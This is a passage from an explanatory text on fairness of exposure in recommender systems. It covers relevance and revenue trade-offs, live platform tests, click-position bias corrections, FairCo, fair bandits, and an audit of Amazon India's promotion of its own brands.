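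FairRec did not finish on the beer data. The size of the data is a more likely cause than integer programming, which Li and colleagues blame, since 12,483 users, 48,971 beers and 20 places require about 12 billion steps. Biswas and colleagues designed FairRec as a simple turn-taking method to avoid integer programming. PFA was almost as fast as the recommender alone.

PFA's corrections depend only on the numerical descriptions of the user and the item, so two kettles with the same description get the same correction, even if one comes from a neglected seller. Its scores also stay fixed after training, so each user keeps seeing the same kettle first, and PFA can balance exposure only by favouring different kettles for different users. Provider totals don't show this limitation.

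Extra exposure also doesn't help an item if users can't act on it. *Give the Long-tail More SPACE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about recommending places to visit. If a fairness rule reserves 30% of recommendations for a museum that nobody can reach, those recommendations produce no visits, however relevant the museum looks. Guaranteed minimum exposure may also send small venues more visitors than they can handle. Zhang and colleagues therefore add artificial users to the training data for neglected places, in numbers that roughly match each place's capacity. A shop can address the same problem more simply by removing out-of-stock kettles before it divides the exposure.

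## What fair exposure costs in relevance and revenue

A fairness rule can rotate equally relevant kettles without making recommendations worse for users, but the harm grows with the gap in relevance between the items it swaps.

### A limit on the loss

Suppose every item on a page has a relevance between a and a + d, so that d is the largest possible gap, and let V be the sum of the position weights. Every order gives out the same total exposure, V. The DCG of any order must then lie between a × V and (a + d) × V, so no reordering can lose more than

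d × V

The limit also holds for random orders, because their expected DCG is an average of the DCGs of fixed orders. The loss can't exceed a fraction d/a of the best DCG, whatever the position weights are.

For six kettles with relevance from 0.80 to 0.75, the log₂ weights add up to 3.305, so the loss in DCG is at most 0.05 × 3.305 = 0.165, or 6.4% of the best DCG. The actual loss from equal exposure is much smaller because most of the attention stays where it was. A tighter limit is d (here 0.05) times the attention that moves between items. If the shop rotates the kettles so that each spends a sixth of the time in each position, each gets an exposure of 0.551. Only the top two kettles lose exposure, 0.529 in total. This lowers the limit to 0.026, or 1.0%, and the actual loss is 0.020, or 0.8%.

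The table compares this case with one in which the first three kettles have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the last three have 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01.

| Rule | DCG, similar kettles | Loss | DCG, three good and three poor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 2.581 | – | 1.713 | – |
| Rotate the top three, and separately the bottom three | 2.575 | 0.2% | 1.707 | 0.3% |
| Rotate all six | 2.561 | 0.8% | 1.338 | 22% |
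| Reverse the order | 2.541 | 1.6% | 0.964 | 44% |

In the second case, nearly all of the loss comes from moving attention from good kettles to poor ones. A shop that rotated only kettles with similar scores would lose 0.3%.

These limits apply to the relevance scores the system uses. If two kettles both score 0.80 but shoppers like one much better, the loss from rotating them is larger than the loss calculated from the scores.

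Fair exposure can reduce relevance less when people's tastes differ. In Yang and colleagues' example with three shoppers, the two ways of showing every kettle twice gave total relevance of 4.45 and 4.35. Showing each shopper their two favourites would give 4.55, so fairness lowers total relevance by only 2% or 4%, although one shopper's scores for the kettles differ by as much as 0.35.

### Measured trade-offs

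A platform can also equalise exposure only partly. Suppose the shop rotates the six kettles for a proportion q of visitors and sorts them by relevance for the rest. The loss of DCG is proportional to q, but the differences in exposure shrink to 1 − q of their original size, and their squares to (1 − q)². Rotating for half of the visitors therefore loses half as much DCG as rotating for everyone, but removes three quarters of the inequality, measured by squared differences. Raising q removes the most inequality per unit of DCG lost when q is small, and little when q is close to 1.

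Diaz and colleagues plot this kind of trade-off as a *disparity-relevance curve*. They gradually randomize an existing ranking and record the exposure disparity (EE-D) and exposure relevance (EE-R) at each step. They randomize either with the score-based Plackett-Luce draw or by swapping random pairs of positions. On document searches and on film recommendations from the MovieLens dataset of 25 million ratings, the score-based method kept more relevance at every level of disparity. Random swapping loses more relevance because it is as likely to promote a poor item as a good one.

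The area under the curve summarises the trade-off in one number, and a larger area is better. On 10,000 web searches, two ordinary ranking models with score-based random draws both reached 0.229. A model that Diaz and colleagues trained for equal expected exposure reached 0.238, a gain of 3.9%. Training made a much bigger difference when the aim was equal exposure for three groups of pages, divided by how well linked they were. In that case, the ordinary models scored 0.112 and 0.108, and a model trained for that aim scored 0.178.

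Newer tests on shopping data show larger losses. Li and colleagues, who developed the adapter PFA, compared it with eight other fairness methods. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the methods that finished. The first three rows use the same basic recommender, and the last uses a more accurate one called SGL.

| Dataset | Loss of NDCG | Gini index before | Gini index after |
|---|---|---|---|
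| Amazon Beauty | 6% to 15% | 0.73 | 0.63 to 0.69 |
| Amazon Movies & TV | 6% to 21% | 0.77 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| RateBeer | 13% to 27% | 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| Amazon Beauty, with SGL | 8% to 35% | 0.70 | 0.64 to 0.68 |

Much of this loss is avoidable because it comes from inefficient methods. On the Beauty data with the basic recommender, FairRec lost the most accuracy and also reduced the Gini index the least. The losses are also much larger than 0.8% because most of these methods move exposure between brands regardless of relevance, not just between similar products.

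Tests on past data may also exaggerate how much fair exposure reduces relevance. They count a recommendation as correct only if the user later bought or rated the item in the recorded data. A shopper who never saw a small brand's face cream could not have bought it, so recommending it counts as a mistake even if the shopper would have liked it.

### When one item earns the platform more

Relevance is only part of what a commercial platform wants. *The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking*, for instance, defines a marketplace's revenue as the commission it takes from sales. A simple version of the platform's full objective is to maximise

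Σᵢ Eᵢ × (uᵢ + β × cᵢ) − λ × unfairness

Here Eᵢ is the exposure of item i, uᵢ is its relevance, and cᵢ is the commission or profit margin the platform expects each time a shopper examines the item. The platform sets β and λ according to how much it values money and fairness.

Suppose two equally relevant kettles cost $40 each, and 5% of the shoppers who view either kettle buy it. The platform takes a 10% commission on kettle A and 15% on kettle B, so it expects $0.20 from each view of A and $0.30 from each view of B. If λ is zero, any positive β puts B first every time. The shopper has no reason to object, but A gets 37% less exposure than B only because its commission rate is lower.

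With the log₂ weights, alternating the two kettles would leave shoppers no worse off but cost the platform 4.3% of its commission from this page. The limit from the start of this section also applies to revenue, with d as the gap in expected commission, which can be large even when two items are identical to shoppers.

The penalty for unfairness must also be large enough to change the ranking. If β is 1 and unfairness is the squared difference between the two exposures, the platform always ranks B first until λ reaches about 0.07. At λ = 0.25, B still comes first 64% of the time. No value of λ produces exact equality as long as the commissions differ, so a platform that wants equality has to make it a fixed requirement.

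*Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) treats fairness as a constraint. The platform chooses a fair solution, such as max-min fairness in sales, and calculates what each item would get under it. It also calculates what each type of user would get from their favourite items. It then maximises revenue while guaranteeing every item at least a proportion δ of its fair outcome and every user type at least a set proportion of its best outcome. A weighted sum of revenue and fairness can give the same result with suitable weights, but a seller can understand "20% of a fair share" more easily than "λ = 0.25".

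They call the proportion of revenue the platform gives up the *price of fairness*, and it depends on how far the interests of the platform, sellers and users diverge. In an example based on theirs, a shop shows one of ten products to each visitor. One product earns $1 per sale, and everybody who sees it buys it. Another earns $100 per sale, but only 10% of those who see it buy it. The other eight each earn $1 per sale and sell to 10% of those who see them. Always showing the $100 product brings in $10 per visitor, while showing all ten equally often brings in $1.18, or 88% less. Guaranteeing each product at least 20% of an equal share, which means showing it to 2% of visitors, would reduce revenue by 18% from the $10 maximum.

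They also simulated a shop with 30 products from Amazon's clothing, shoes and jewelry category and 2,000 visitors, each of whom saw up to three products. FairRec and TFROM, another method that considers both users and items, reduced revenue by about 38%. The new method kept the loss within 10% with both guarantees set at 20%, but a 20% guarantee is much weaker than FairRec's, so the methods were not compared at equal fairness. The researchers also assigned each product a random revenue between 0.5 and 1.5 and chose the products whose relevance varied most between types of user, so the 38% loss is little evidence of what a real shop would lose.

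In an early industrial study from 2018, Rishabh Mehrotra and colleagues at Spotify used logged data to estimate how listeners would respond if recommendations balanced relevance against fair representation of artists. They concluded that artists could be represented much more fairly without a noticeable drop in listeners' satisfaction.

### Live tests

There is little evidence from live tests. The tests below gave extra exposure to new, niche or unfamiliar items, and none compared equal exposure with a fixed order among similar items. Platforms ran most of these tests on their own systems, and they have less reason to publish failures than successes.

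The closest example to a guaranteed minimum comes from Seznam.cz, which runs the most visited content platform in the Czech Republic. In *Bypassing the Popularity Bias*, Blahut and Koupil (2024) selected specialised publishers with high-quality content but low revenue, and set a minimum number of views for each of their items. The system looked for the users most likely to want each item below the minimum, and reserved up to three of every 20 places for such items.

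In the best version, the system chose which users saw the inserted items by predicted interest. The less popular half of all items increased its share of exposure by 33.3%, while the share of the top 1% fell by 1.6%. The average user's click-through rate fell by 1.04% and the number of clicks by 1.67%. When the system chose users at random, the less popular half's share rose by only 9.2%, and users clicked on the inserted items a quarter as often.

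After Seznam adopted the method, the reserved places supplied only about 40% of the minimum exposure on average. The main recommender supplied the rest, apparently because it learned from the first clicks which users liked the items. A guarantee can therefore require fewer reserved places over time than it does at first. But the test measured views and clicks, not what publishers earned.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Growth*, added a separate stream of new products to search results on Taobao, Alibaba's marketplace. Their model estimates how much a click today will increase a product's later sales, and favours products with high potential. In tests lasting more than two months, sales of new products rose by 5.39% in value and total search sales by 0.31%. Supported new products also had 20% more transactions after their first 30 days than those in a control group.

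Wang and colleagues conclude that new products' gain in sales did not simply come from other products. Total search sales rose 0.31% and sales of new products rose 5.39%, but older products may still have lost sales. If new products make up more than about 6% of search sales, their increase is larger than the total increase, so sales of older products must have fallen. The method also selects only about 2 million of more than 200 million new products each day, so a new kettle that just misses the selection gets no help.

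*Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) describes a delivery platform that changed its ranking to encourage customers to try unfamiliar shops and restaurants. In a two-week test in ten countries, first-time orders from a store rose by 5.5% and the overall conversion rate rose by 0.16%. Advertising revenue fell, and in a later version it fell by 0.43%. The researchers attribute this to an older ranking model that still chose the advertisements, but the result shows that giving unfamiliar stores better exposure can reduce one source of income while orders rise.

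### Do providers stay?

The usual business case for fair exposure is that neglected providers leave, which gives users less choice. Yang and colleagues make this argument in the introduction to their VerFair paper but offer no data for it. The argument is hard to test because an ordinary experiment splits users into two groups, but every provider still serves both.

Dividing the sellers instead can overstate the effect of promotion, because promoted sellers may take sales from the others. Suppose a shop promotes half of its kettle makers, and each takes ten sales from a different maker in the other half. The experiment will show a difference of 20 sales per maker, although promoting every maker would change nothing. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (2024) analyses a further complication, in which the results of the test feed back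 into the ranking and affect both halves.

The short-video platform Kwai avoids most of this by splitting both viewers and creators into test and control groups. Viewers see only videos by creators in their own group, so they have fewer videos to choose from. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) shows that this smaller selection lowers average engagement by the same proportion for creators as for viewers, so results from small groups may not match those on the full platform.

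Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Creator-Side Recommender System*, used Kwai's design to test a system that controls 2% of all exposure and finds 200 suitable viewers for each new video. With the first version, 11.7% more new videos reached 1,000 views, and four later versions added further gains. In a 21-day test of the final version, the number of creators posting each day rose gradually to 2.9% above the control group. The number of active users and their viewing time did not fall.

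This is the best live evidence that exposure keeps providers active, but it has limits. The system targets viewers who will like or comment on a video, because creators can see those reactions, so the effect may come more from encouragement than from exposure. The control group's system already favoured new videos with few views, so the test compared two ways of helping creators. Sellers may also respond differently, because posting a video costs much less than stocking a warehouse.

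Mathematical models of the problem usually assume that providers leave if they get too little exposure, as the overview *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) explains. In an example from *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), the chance that a creator stays is

1 / (1 + exp(−100 × (exposure − 0.10)))

where exposure is the creator's share of the total. One creator has broad appeal, another makes videos that a small group values highly, and a third makes videos that nobody likes. Ranking by relevance gives the niche creator 4.8% of exposure, so that creator will almost certainly leave. A guaranteed minimum can prevent this, but it also forces the platform to show the third creator's videos.

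The same formula shows that giving similar items equal exposure can conflict with retaining their providers. If 20 equally good kettle makers each get 5% of exposure, each has a 0.7% chance of staying, and the shop will probably lose all of them. If the shop gives eight of them 12.5% each and the others nothing, it can expect to keep about seven. This example depends on a very sharp threshold. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) argues more generally that fairness is at best a rough guide to retention, because people differ in how much exposure they need. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) proposes basing fairness on providers' income instead of their exposure.

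### Do providers still try to improve?

The main economic argument against fair exposure is that providers have less reason to improve their items if they get the same attention either way. How far this is true depends on the rule and on how close the competition is. Suppose two kettles, A and B, share a page, and the maker of A can improve it slightly or substantially.

| Kettle A's relevance | Kettle B's relevance | Gain in A's exposure when sorted | When proportional to relevance | When equal |
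|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.805 | 58% | 0.6% | 0 |
| 0.55 → 0.65 | 0.80 | 0 | 10% | 0 |

When items are sorted, an item gains a lot by overtaking a close rival but nothing by narrowing the gap with a distant one. Under proportional exposure it gains from both, though only slightly from overtaking the close rival, and under equal exposure it gains from neither.

Even under equal exposure, a better product can earn more from each view. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) models a newcomer who chooses a quality level in response to the platform's exposure rule and receives a fixed share of the revenue from engagement. If exposure were fixed in this model, the newcomer's income would be exposure times quality times the revenue share, so higher quality would still earn more. A newcomer who expects no views has no such incentive to raise quality,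 and guaranteed exposure would create one.

Some evidence suggests that creators respond when a platform changes how it distributes attention. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) reports a three-week live test of a method that rewards creators for serving niche audiences. Views of content less than two hours old rose by 3.7%, and the average user saw 0.71% more topics. The researchers take these results as a sign that many creators began making more specialised content, although the new ranking itself could have caused part of the change.

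Creators with more than 1,000 followers were active 0.17% more often, and other creators 0.06% more often. The popular creators were 0.2% less active than the control group in the first week, but 0.24% more active in the second and 0.48% more active in the third. The researchers suggest that three weeks may have been too short for most creators to adapt. A manufacturer needs much longer to redesign a kettle, so a test of this length could not show whether fair exposure makes products better or worse.

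## Relevance learned from clicks, and new items

Most of the methods described so far take relevance scores as given. But platforms learn many of these scores from clicks, and people can only click on items they see. An item near the top therefore collects clicks faster than an equally good item below it, and a small early difference can become permanent.

### How two identical articles drift apart

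Suppose a news page lists two equally good articles. Every visitor looks at the first position and half of them also look at the second. One in five people who look at an article click on it. The page puts the article with more clicks first and tosses a coin when they are level. On average, each visitor changes an article's click count C as follows:

C(t + 1) = C(t) + 0.2 × v(position at time t)

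Here v is 1 for the first position and 0.5 for the second. The table shows the average counts if article A happens to get the first two clicks and stays ahead.

| Further visitors | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 22 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 202 | 100 |

Anyone who took these counts as a measure of quality would conclude that A is twice as good as B.

Luck can reverse the order early on, but this soon becomes unlikely. With each visitor, the leader's advantage grows by one click with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and shrinks by one with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. An article that is d clicks behind therefore has a probability of (0.08/0.18)^d of ever catching up, which is 44% for one click, 20% for two and less than 2% for five. The article that first takes the lead has a 78% chance of staying ahead in the long run.

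Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, describe the same problem for a front page with 20 articles. They point out that even with unlimited feedback, click counts would not reliably measure how many people want to read each article.

### The music-market experiment

A real market can't be rerun to see whether the same products would succeed again, so Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several copies of one market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a website popular with teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs.

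In each of two experiments, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people, who could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, each world's songs appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top.

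In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without download counts. A song's market share also varied more between worlds than chance would explain. Chance alone would produce some variation, because each world had only about 17 downloads per song in the first experiment and 21 in the second. To account for this, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the group without download counts into random halves and compared the two.

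Inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues found that the songs the independent group liked best rarely did badly and those it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank. Early luck therefore seems to matter most when many items are about equally good, which is also when a fixed order is hardest to justify.

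The experiments can't show how much of the effect came from position alone, because a successful song in the second experiment had both a higher place and a higher visible count. The participants also differed, with 36% women and girls in the first experiment and 74% in the second. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though not for the market as a whole.

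### Correcting clicks for position

*Inverse propensity weighting* corrects click counts by giving more weight to clicks on items that fewer people see. Let cₜ be 1 if visitor t clicks on an item and 0 otherwise, and let pₜ be the probability that this visitor examines it. After T visitors, the estimate of the item's relevance is

R̂ = (1/T) × Σ cₜ / pₜ

In the two-article example, 1,000 visitors produce about 200 further clicks on A and 100 on B. Each click on A counts as one and each click on B as two, so both articles get an estimate of 0.2. The method works because people click only if they examine an item and want it. For an item with relevance r, the expected value of c/p is (p × r)/p = r. Morik and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average for any sequence of rankings, even when earlier clicks determined later positions.

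They use a similar correction to train a model of what each individual user wants. For a prediction R̂, the model minimises the sum of

R̂² + (c/p) × (c − 2R̂)

On average, this equals (r − R̂)², the squared error that the platform would calculate if it knew what the user wanted.

The correction makes relevance estimates less precise. If only 5% of visitors examine a position, each click there counts as 20, so one lucky click can change the estimate greatly. To estimate a relevance of 0.2 equally precisely, the platform needs about 25 times as many visitors to that position as to one that everybody examines. If nobody ever sees an item, no correction can recover its relevance from clicks.

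The examination probabilities must also be right. Platforms can estimate them by swapping items between positions and comparing the clicks. If a platform assumes that half of visitors look at the second position when only a quarter do, article B's corrected estimate will be 0.1 instead of 0.2, and B will still look half as good as A.

### FairCo: a boost that grows with the shortfall

Even accurate relevance scores can produce very unequal exposure, as the six kettles showed. FairCo, the algorithm that Morik and colleagues propose, corrects this while it is still learning how relevant the items are. For each visitor, it sorts items by

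score = R̂ + λ × shortfall

All items from the same provider G have the same shortfall. After t visitors, it is

t × max over H of [Exposure(H)/Merit(H) − Exposure(G)/Merit(G)]

The maximum is over all providers H. Exposure is the average per item and per visitor so far, and merit is the average estimated relevance of the provider's items. The provider with the most exposure for its merit has a shortfall of zero. Engineers call this kind of rule a *proportional controller* because the correction is proportional to the error. A thermostat that increases the heat as the room gets colder works the same way.

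Suppose two publishers have one article each, with relevance 0.51 and 0.49, and half of readers look at the second position. With λ = 0.01, the value that Morik and colleagues used, the boost develops as follows:

| Visitor | Boost for the second article | Article shown first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | First |
| 2 | 0.009 | First |
| 3 | 0.019 | First |
| 4 | 0.028 | Second |
| 5 | 0.018 | First |
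| 6 | 0.027 | Second |

The second article ranks first whenever its boost exceeds the gap of 0.02. In the long run, the first article is on top 53% of the time, and the two articles get exposures of 0.765 and 0.735, a ratio of 51 to 49. A larger λ changes the order sooner but can make it swing back and forth, while a smaller one corrects it more slowly and smoothly.

Once the merit estimates have settled, the average disparity shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/t for any positive λ. This holds however unfair the earlier rankings were, but only if ranking a disadvantaged provider first reduces its shortfall.

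Morik and colleagues tested FairCo on simulated readers of real news articles. Each trial had 30 articles with known political leanings, and readers were more likely to want articles close to their own leaning. Everyone saw the same ranking, which FairCo adjusted to make clicks, rather than exposure, proportional to relevance.

Ranking by click counts produced the lowest NDCG and high unfairness. The average error in its relevance estimates stayed at about 0.25, however many readers arrived. Inverse propensity weighting produced the highest NDCG and an error that approached zero, but its ranking was only slightly fairer. FairCo was much fairer, with a slightly lower NDCG. When a block of right-leaning readers arrived first and gave right-leaning articles a head start, the ranking by click counts became more unfair, while FairCo stayed fair.

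FairCo did about as well as a linear program that recalculated the ranking for each reader, and needed far less computation. In a second simulation, with 100 films from five studios and a personalised ranking for each user, it again reduced unfairness with only a small drop in NDCG. But making clicks proportional to merit sometimes made exposure less fair, so a platform has to choose which of the two to make fair.

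These tests favour the method because the simulated readers examined each position with exactly the probability that the correction assumed, which real readers will not do.

### When the platform is unsure which item is better

FairCo uses a single estimate of each item's merit, even if it is based on only a few clicks. Under the uncertainty rule of Singh and colleagues, an item should instead appear at the top in proportion to the probability that it belongs there.

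Suppose a shop has room to show one kettle. Thousands of shoppers have viewed an established kettle, so the shop knows its relevance is 0.6. A new kettle has no record, and the shop considers every relevance from 0 to 1 equally likely. The new kettle has a 40% chance of being better. But its expected relevance is 0.5, so a shop that sorts by expected relevance will never show it or learn whether it is good.

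The number φ sets how much of its fair share each item must get.

| Rule | Established kettle shown | New kettle shown | Expected relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by expected relevance (φ = 0) | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Half fair (φ = 0.5) | 80% | 20% | 0.58 |
| Fully fair (φ = 1) | 60% | 40% | 0.56 |

Singh and colleagues use *Thompson sampling* to make a ranking fully fair. For each visitor, the system draws a relevance value for each item from that item's probability distribution and sorts the items by these values. The new kettle's value is above 0.6 in 40% of cases, so it comes first for 40% of visitors.

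The split changes as the shop learns. If eight of the first ten shoppers who see the new kettle want it, the chance that it is the better one rises to 88%. If only three do, the chance falls to 3%. The shop gives up 7% of expected relevance at the start, and less as the evidence builds up.

For partial fairness, a platform can show some visitors the sorted order and others a ranking drawn by Thompson sampling. Singh and colleagues found that a linear program usually loses less relevance than this mix for the same φ, because sorting already gives many items part of the exposure they are due. The program is practical for several hundred items.

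In a test on film ratings, the researchers ranked 40 films from one genre using a tenth of the available ratings. Full fairness lowered NDCG by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2% under the most extreme settings. They acknowledge that the industry considers 2% substantial. The loss is small partly because the data were so sparse that the sorted ranking made many mistakes too. They also gave fairer rankings to half of the users of a live system that recommended papers at the KDD 2020 research conference. From both studies, they concluded that high levels of fairness make rankings only slightly less useful to users. Conference papers don't compete for sales, so a shop might get a different result.

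### Bandits that keep sharing

Thompson sampling comes from research on *multi-armed bandits*, algorithms that repeatedly choose one of several options, observe the response and update their estimates of each option. They are named after the problem of a gambler choosing between slot machines. A bandit algorithm must balance using the option that looks best now against *exploration*, trying uncertain options to learn about them.

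Exploration and fairness partly overlap because both require showing items that might turn out to be the best. A bandit that uses Thompson sampling satisfies Singh and colleagues' uncertainty rule at every step, even if its designers only want more clicks. But as the uncertainty about which item is best disappears from its estimates, the bandit stops showing the others, which the uncertainty rule allows but proportional exposure does not.

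Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, object to this winner-takes-all outcome. If one music album has a click rate of 10% and another 9%, an ordinary bandit will end up showing almost only the first. They instead require the probability of showing option a to be

π(a) = f(μₐ) / Σ f(μ)

where μₐ is the option's true average reward, such as its click rate, and f turns this into merit. The sum runs over all the options. If merit equals the click rate, the albums get 52.6% and 47.4% of the exposure. This costs the site 4.7% of its clicks for as long as both albums are on offer, unlike the temporary cost of exploration. A steeper f reduces the cost but brings back winner-takes-all.

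The algorithm has to learn the click rates while it shares exposure. Wang and colleagues offer two versions:

- **FairX-TS** draws a plausible click rate for each option from its beliefs, calculates the fair shares for those rates, and picks an option at random according to the shares.
- **FairX-UCB** works out a range of plausible rates for each option. Within these ranges, it chooses the rates that would bring the most clicks under fair shares, then picks an option according to those shares. This requires more difficult calculations.

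They measure unfairness during learning by adding up the differences between the fair shares and the shares the algorithm used, over all options and visitors. Always showing the first album adds 0.95 to this total with every visitor. Under both new algorithms, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of visitors, so with 100 times as many visitors, the average per visitor is about a tenth as large.

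This guarantee holds only if every option has some minimum merit and merit does not change sharply when the click rate changes slightly. Otherwise, small errors in the estimated click rates could produce large errors in the shares.

Some earlier fair bandit algorithms required only meritocratic fairness, which allows the best option to receive all the exposure, while others guaranteed each option a minimum share regardless of merit.

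*Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) points out that exposure exactly proportional to merit can be impossible when a bandit chooses several items at once, as it can be in rankings. Suppose a shop has three products with merits of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and shows each visitor two of them. Proportional exposure would require showing the first product to 160% of visitors.

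### Comparing new creators in pairs

In the tests described in the previous section, Taobao and Kwai reserve exposure for new items on platforms full of established ones. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, model a platform where all the creators are new and all users agree on who is better. The platform recommends one creator at a time to each user, and the user follows that creator only if the creator is better than everyone the user already follows. An outcome is fair to the third-best creator, for example, if at most two others have at least as many followers.

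In this model, a creator can lose followers just by appearing after someone better. Jaoua and colleagues therefore begin by dividing users into equal groups, one for each ordered pair of creators. One group sees A and then B, while another sees B and then A. With n creators and k users in each group, the creator with quality rank i has

k × (2n − i − 1)

followers after these two recommendations. For three creators and six users, this gives the best creator four followers, the second three and the third two. The order is right, and creators next to each other in quality have similar numbers. After that, the platform can use any recommendation method.

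The researchers ran 20,000 simulations with 100 creators and 49,500 users. When pairwise comparison came first, every creator got a fair outcome in at least 80% of runs. Without it, the worst-off creator got a fair outcome in 57% of runs when the platform recommended creators in proportion to their followers, and in 58% when it recommended them at random. Creators of medium quality gained the most, which is consistent with the music experiment. Users found good creators about as quickly with pairwise comparison as without it.

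The number of users needed grows quickly, because 100 creators form 9,900 ordered pairs and 1,000 form 999,000. Users' mistakes increase it further. If users judge correctly 90% of the time, the researchers' formula requires 22 users per ordered pair for a 95% chance that the better creator wins a single comparison. That is about 218,000 users for 100 creators. The method therefore suits a small set of comparable newcomers better than a whole marketplace, where tastes also differ.

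Pairwise comparison also works less well on platforms that already have a biased history. Jaoua and colleagues tested this with 100 film-noir titles, using MovieLens ratings as the history and IMDb scores as the measure of quality. With less than about 5% of the history loaded, pairwise comparison still beat both other methods, with more than 70% of its outcomes fair. At 5.3%, the three methods performed about equally well. With more history, its share of fair outcomes fell to about 40%, below that of recommending by popularity. The lowest-quality films suffered most.

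In the model, some of this damage is permanent. If every user already follows the best and third-best creators, nobody will follow the second-best, whatever the platform recommends. Real users are less rigid, since someone who owns a good kettle may still buy another. But Patro and colleagues doubt that rebalancing exposure later will undo an early advantage, and say nobody has yet shown this in practice. Jaoua and colleagues suggest running the pairwise comparison on new users of an established platform, who have no history there. If their choices differ from the existing popularity ranking, the ranking is probably biased.

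## Product panels, paid placement and the platform's own brands

A shopper who opens the page for a kettle usually finds rows of other kettles further down. On Amazon, some of these panels have had the heading "Customers who viewed this item also viewed" and others "Sponsored products related to this item". The platform fills the first kind, called *organic*, with products it predicts will interest the shopper. Advertisers pay for placement in the second kind, called *sponsored*. Both kinds bring visitors to products they never searched for, so a seller's exposure depends partly on which other products' pages show its listing.

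### How exposure flows between product pages

Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *When the Umpire is also a Player*, treat the panels as a *related-item network*. Each product is a point in the network, and a link runs from product i to product j if j appears in a panel on i's page. To estimate exposure, they simulate a shopper who wanders through the network. At each step, the shopper follows a link with probability 1 − α, or jumps to some other product with probability α. After many steps, the share of visits that each page receives settles down, and this share is the product's exposure:

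Exposure(j) = α × t(j) + (1 − α) × Σᵢ Exposure(i) × w(i, j)

Here t(j) is the chance that a jump lands on product j, and w(i, j) is the share of shoppers following a link from product i who go to product j. The calculation is a variant of PageRank, the method Google's founders used to rank web pages.

Suppose a shop sells five kettles, A to E. A's page links only to B, and the pages of B and C link only to A. The pages of D and E each link to A and C, and shoppers follow the two links equally often. With α = 0.15 and jumps equally likely to land on any kettle, exposure is as follows:

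| Kettle | Pages that link to it | Exposure | Exposure if A's page links to C instead of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | 46% | 46% |
| B | A | 42% | 3% |
| C | D, E | 6% | 45% |
| D | None | 3% | 3% |
| E | None | 3% | 3% |

B has one link and C has two, but B gets more than seven times as much exposure because its link is on the page that shoppers visit most. If B and C are equally similar to A, the choice between them makes no difference to shoppers, but it determines which maker gets almost half of all visits.

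Dash and colleagues made the simulation more realistic in two ways. Jumps are more likely to land on products with many ratings, since shoppers often start from a popular item. Links to products on later screens of a panel also get less weight. Amazon's panels showed seven products at a time, and each further screen gets half the weight of the one before. All seven products on a screen count equally, so the model ignores any advantage the first has over the seventh.

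### The audit of Amazon India

The researchers used this network to study Amazon's *own brands*, products that it makes or brands itself, such as AmazonBasics batteries. Starting from one product on Amazon's Indian site, their software followed the panels from page to page until it found nothing new. It found 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries. Amazon's own brands accounted for about 160 of the backpacks (1.5%) and about 17 of the batteries (0.3%).

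They then compared the organic and sponsored networks on four measures:

- **Promotion bias** compares how many pages link to Amazon's products and to other products.
- **Ranking bias** sorts all products by their number of incoming links and measures how far Amazon's products are from being spread evenly through the list, with most weight on the top.
- **Core representation** counts Amazon's products in the densely linked middle of the network, which shoppers pass through often.
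- **Exposure bias** compares every product's exposure in the two networks, using the simulated shopper.

| | Backpacks, organic | Backpacks, sponsored | Batteries, organic | Batteries, sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of pages linking to an Amazon product | 45 | 164 | 46 | 520 |
| Average number of pages linking to another product | 34 | 52 | 11 | 9 |
| Share of Amazon's products in the innermost core | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |
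| Share of Amazon's products in the inner half of the core levels | 57% | 67% | 65% | 94% |

For both batteries and backpacks, ranking bias was almost eight times as high in the sponsored network as in the organic one. In the sponsored battery panels, Amazon's handful of products received nearly 25% of all exposure, 160% more than in the organic panels. Amazon's backpacks received about 5.5% of sponsored exposure.

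Dash and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for product ratings, the number of ratings, seller ratings and whether Amazon handled delivery, because better products might deserve more links. They estimated that an Amazon backpack had 17% fewer organic links than a comparable backpack but 2.1 times as many sponsored ones. For an Amazon battery, they estimated 2.6 times as many organic links and about 15 times as many sponsored ones, but these figures rest on very few Amazon products.

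The audit's main weakness is that it treats the organic panels as an unbiased record of what shoppers want. Amazon's search results and advertisements influence which products people find and browse. Amazon's batteries already had four times as many organic links as other batteries. If earlier promotion produced some of those links, the audit understates Amazon's total advantage.

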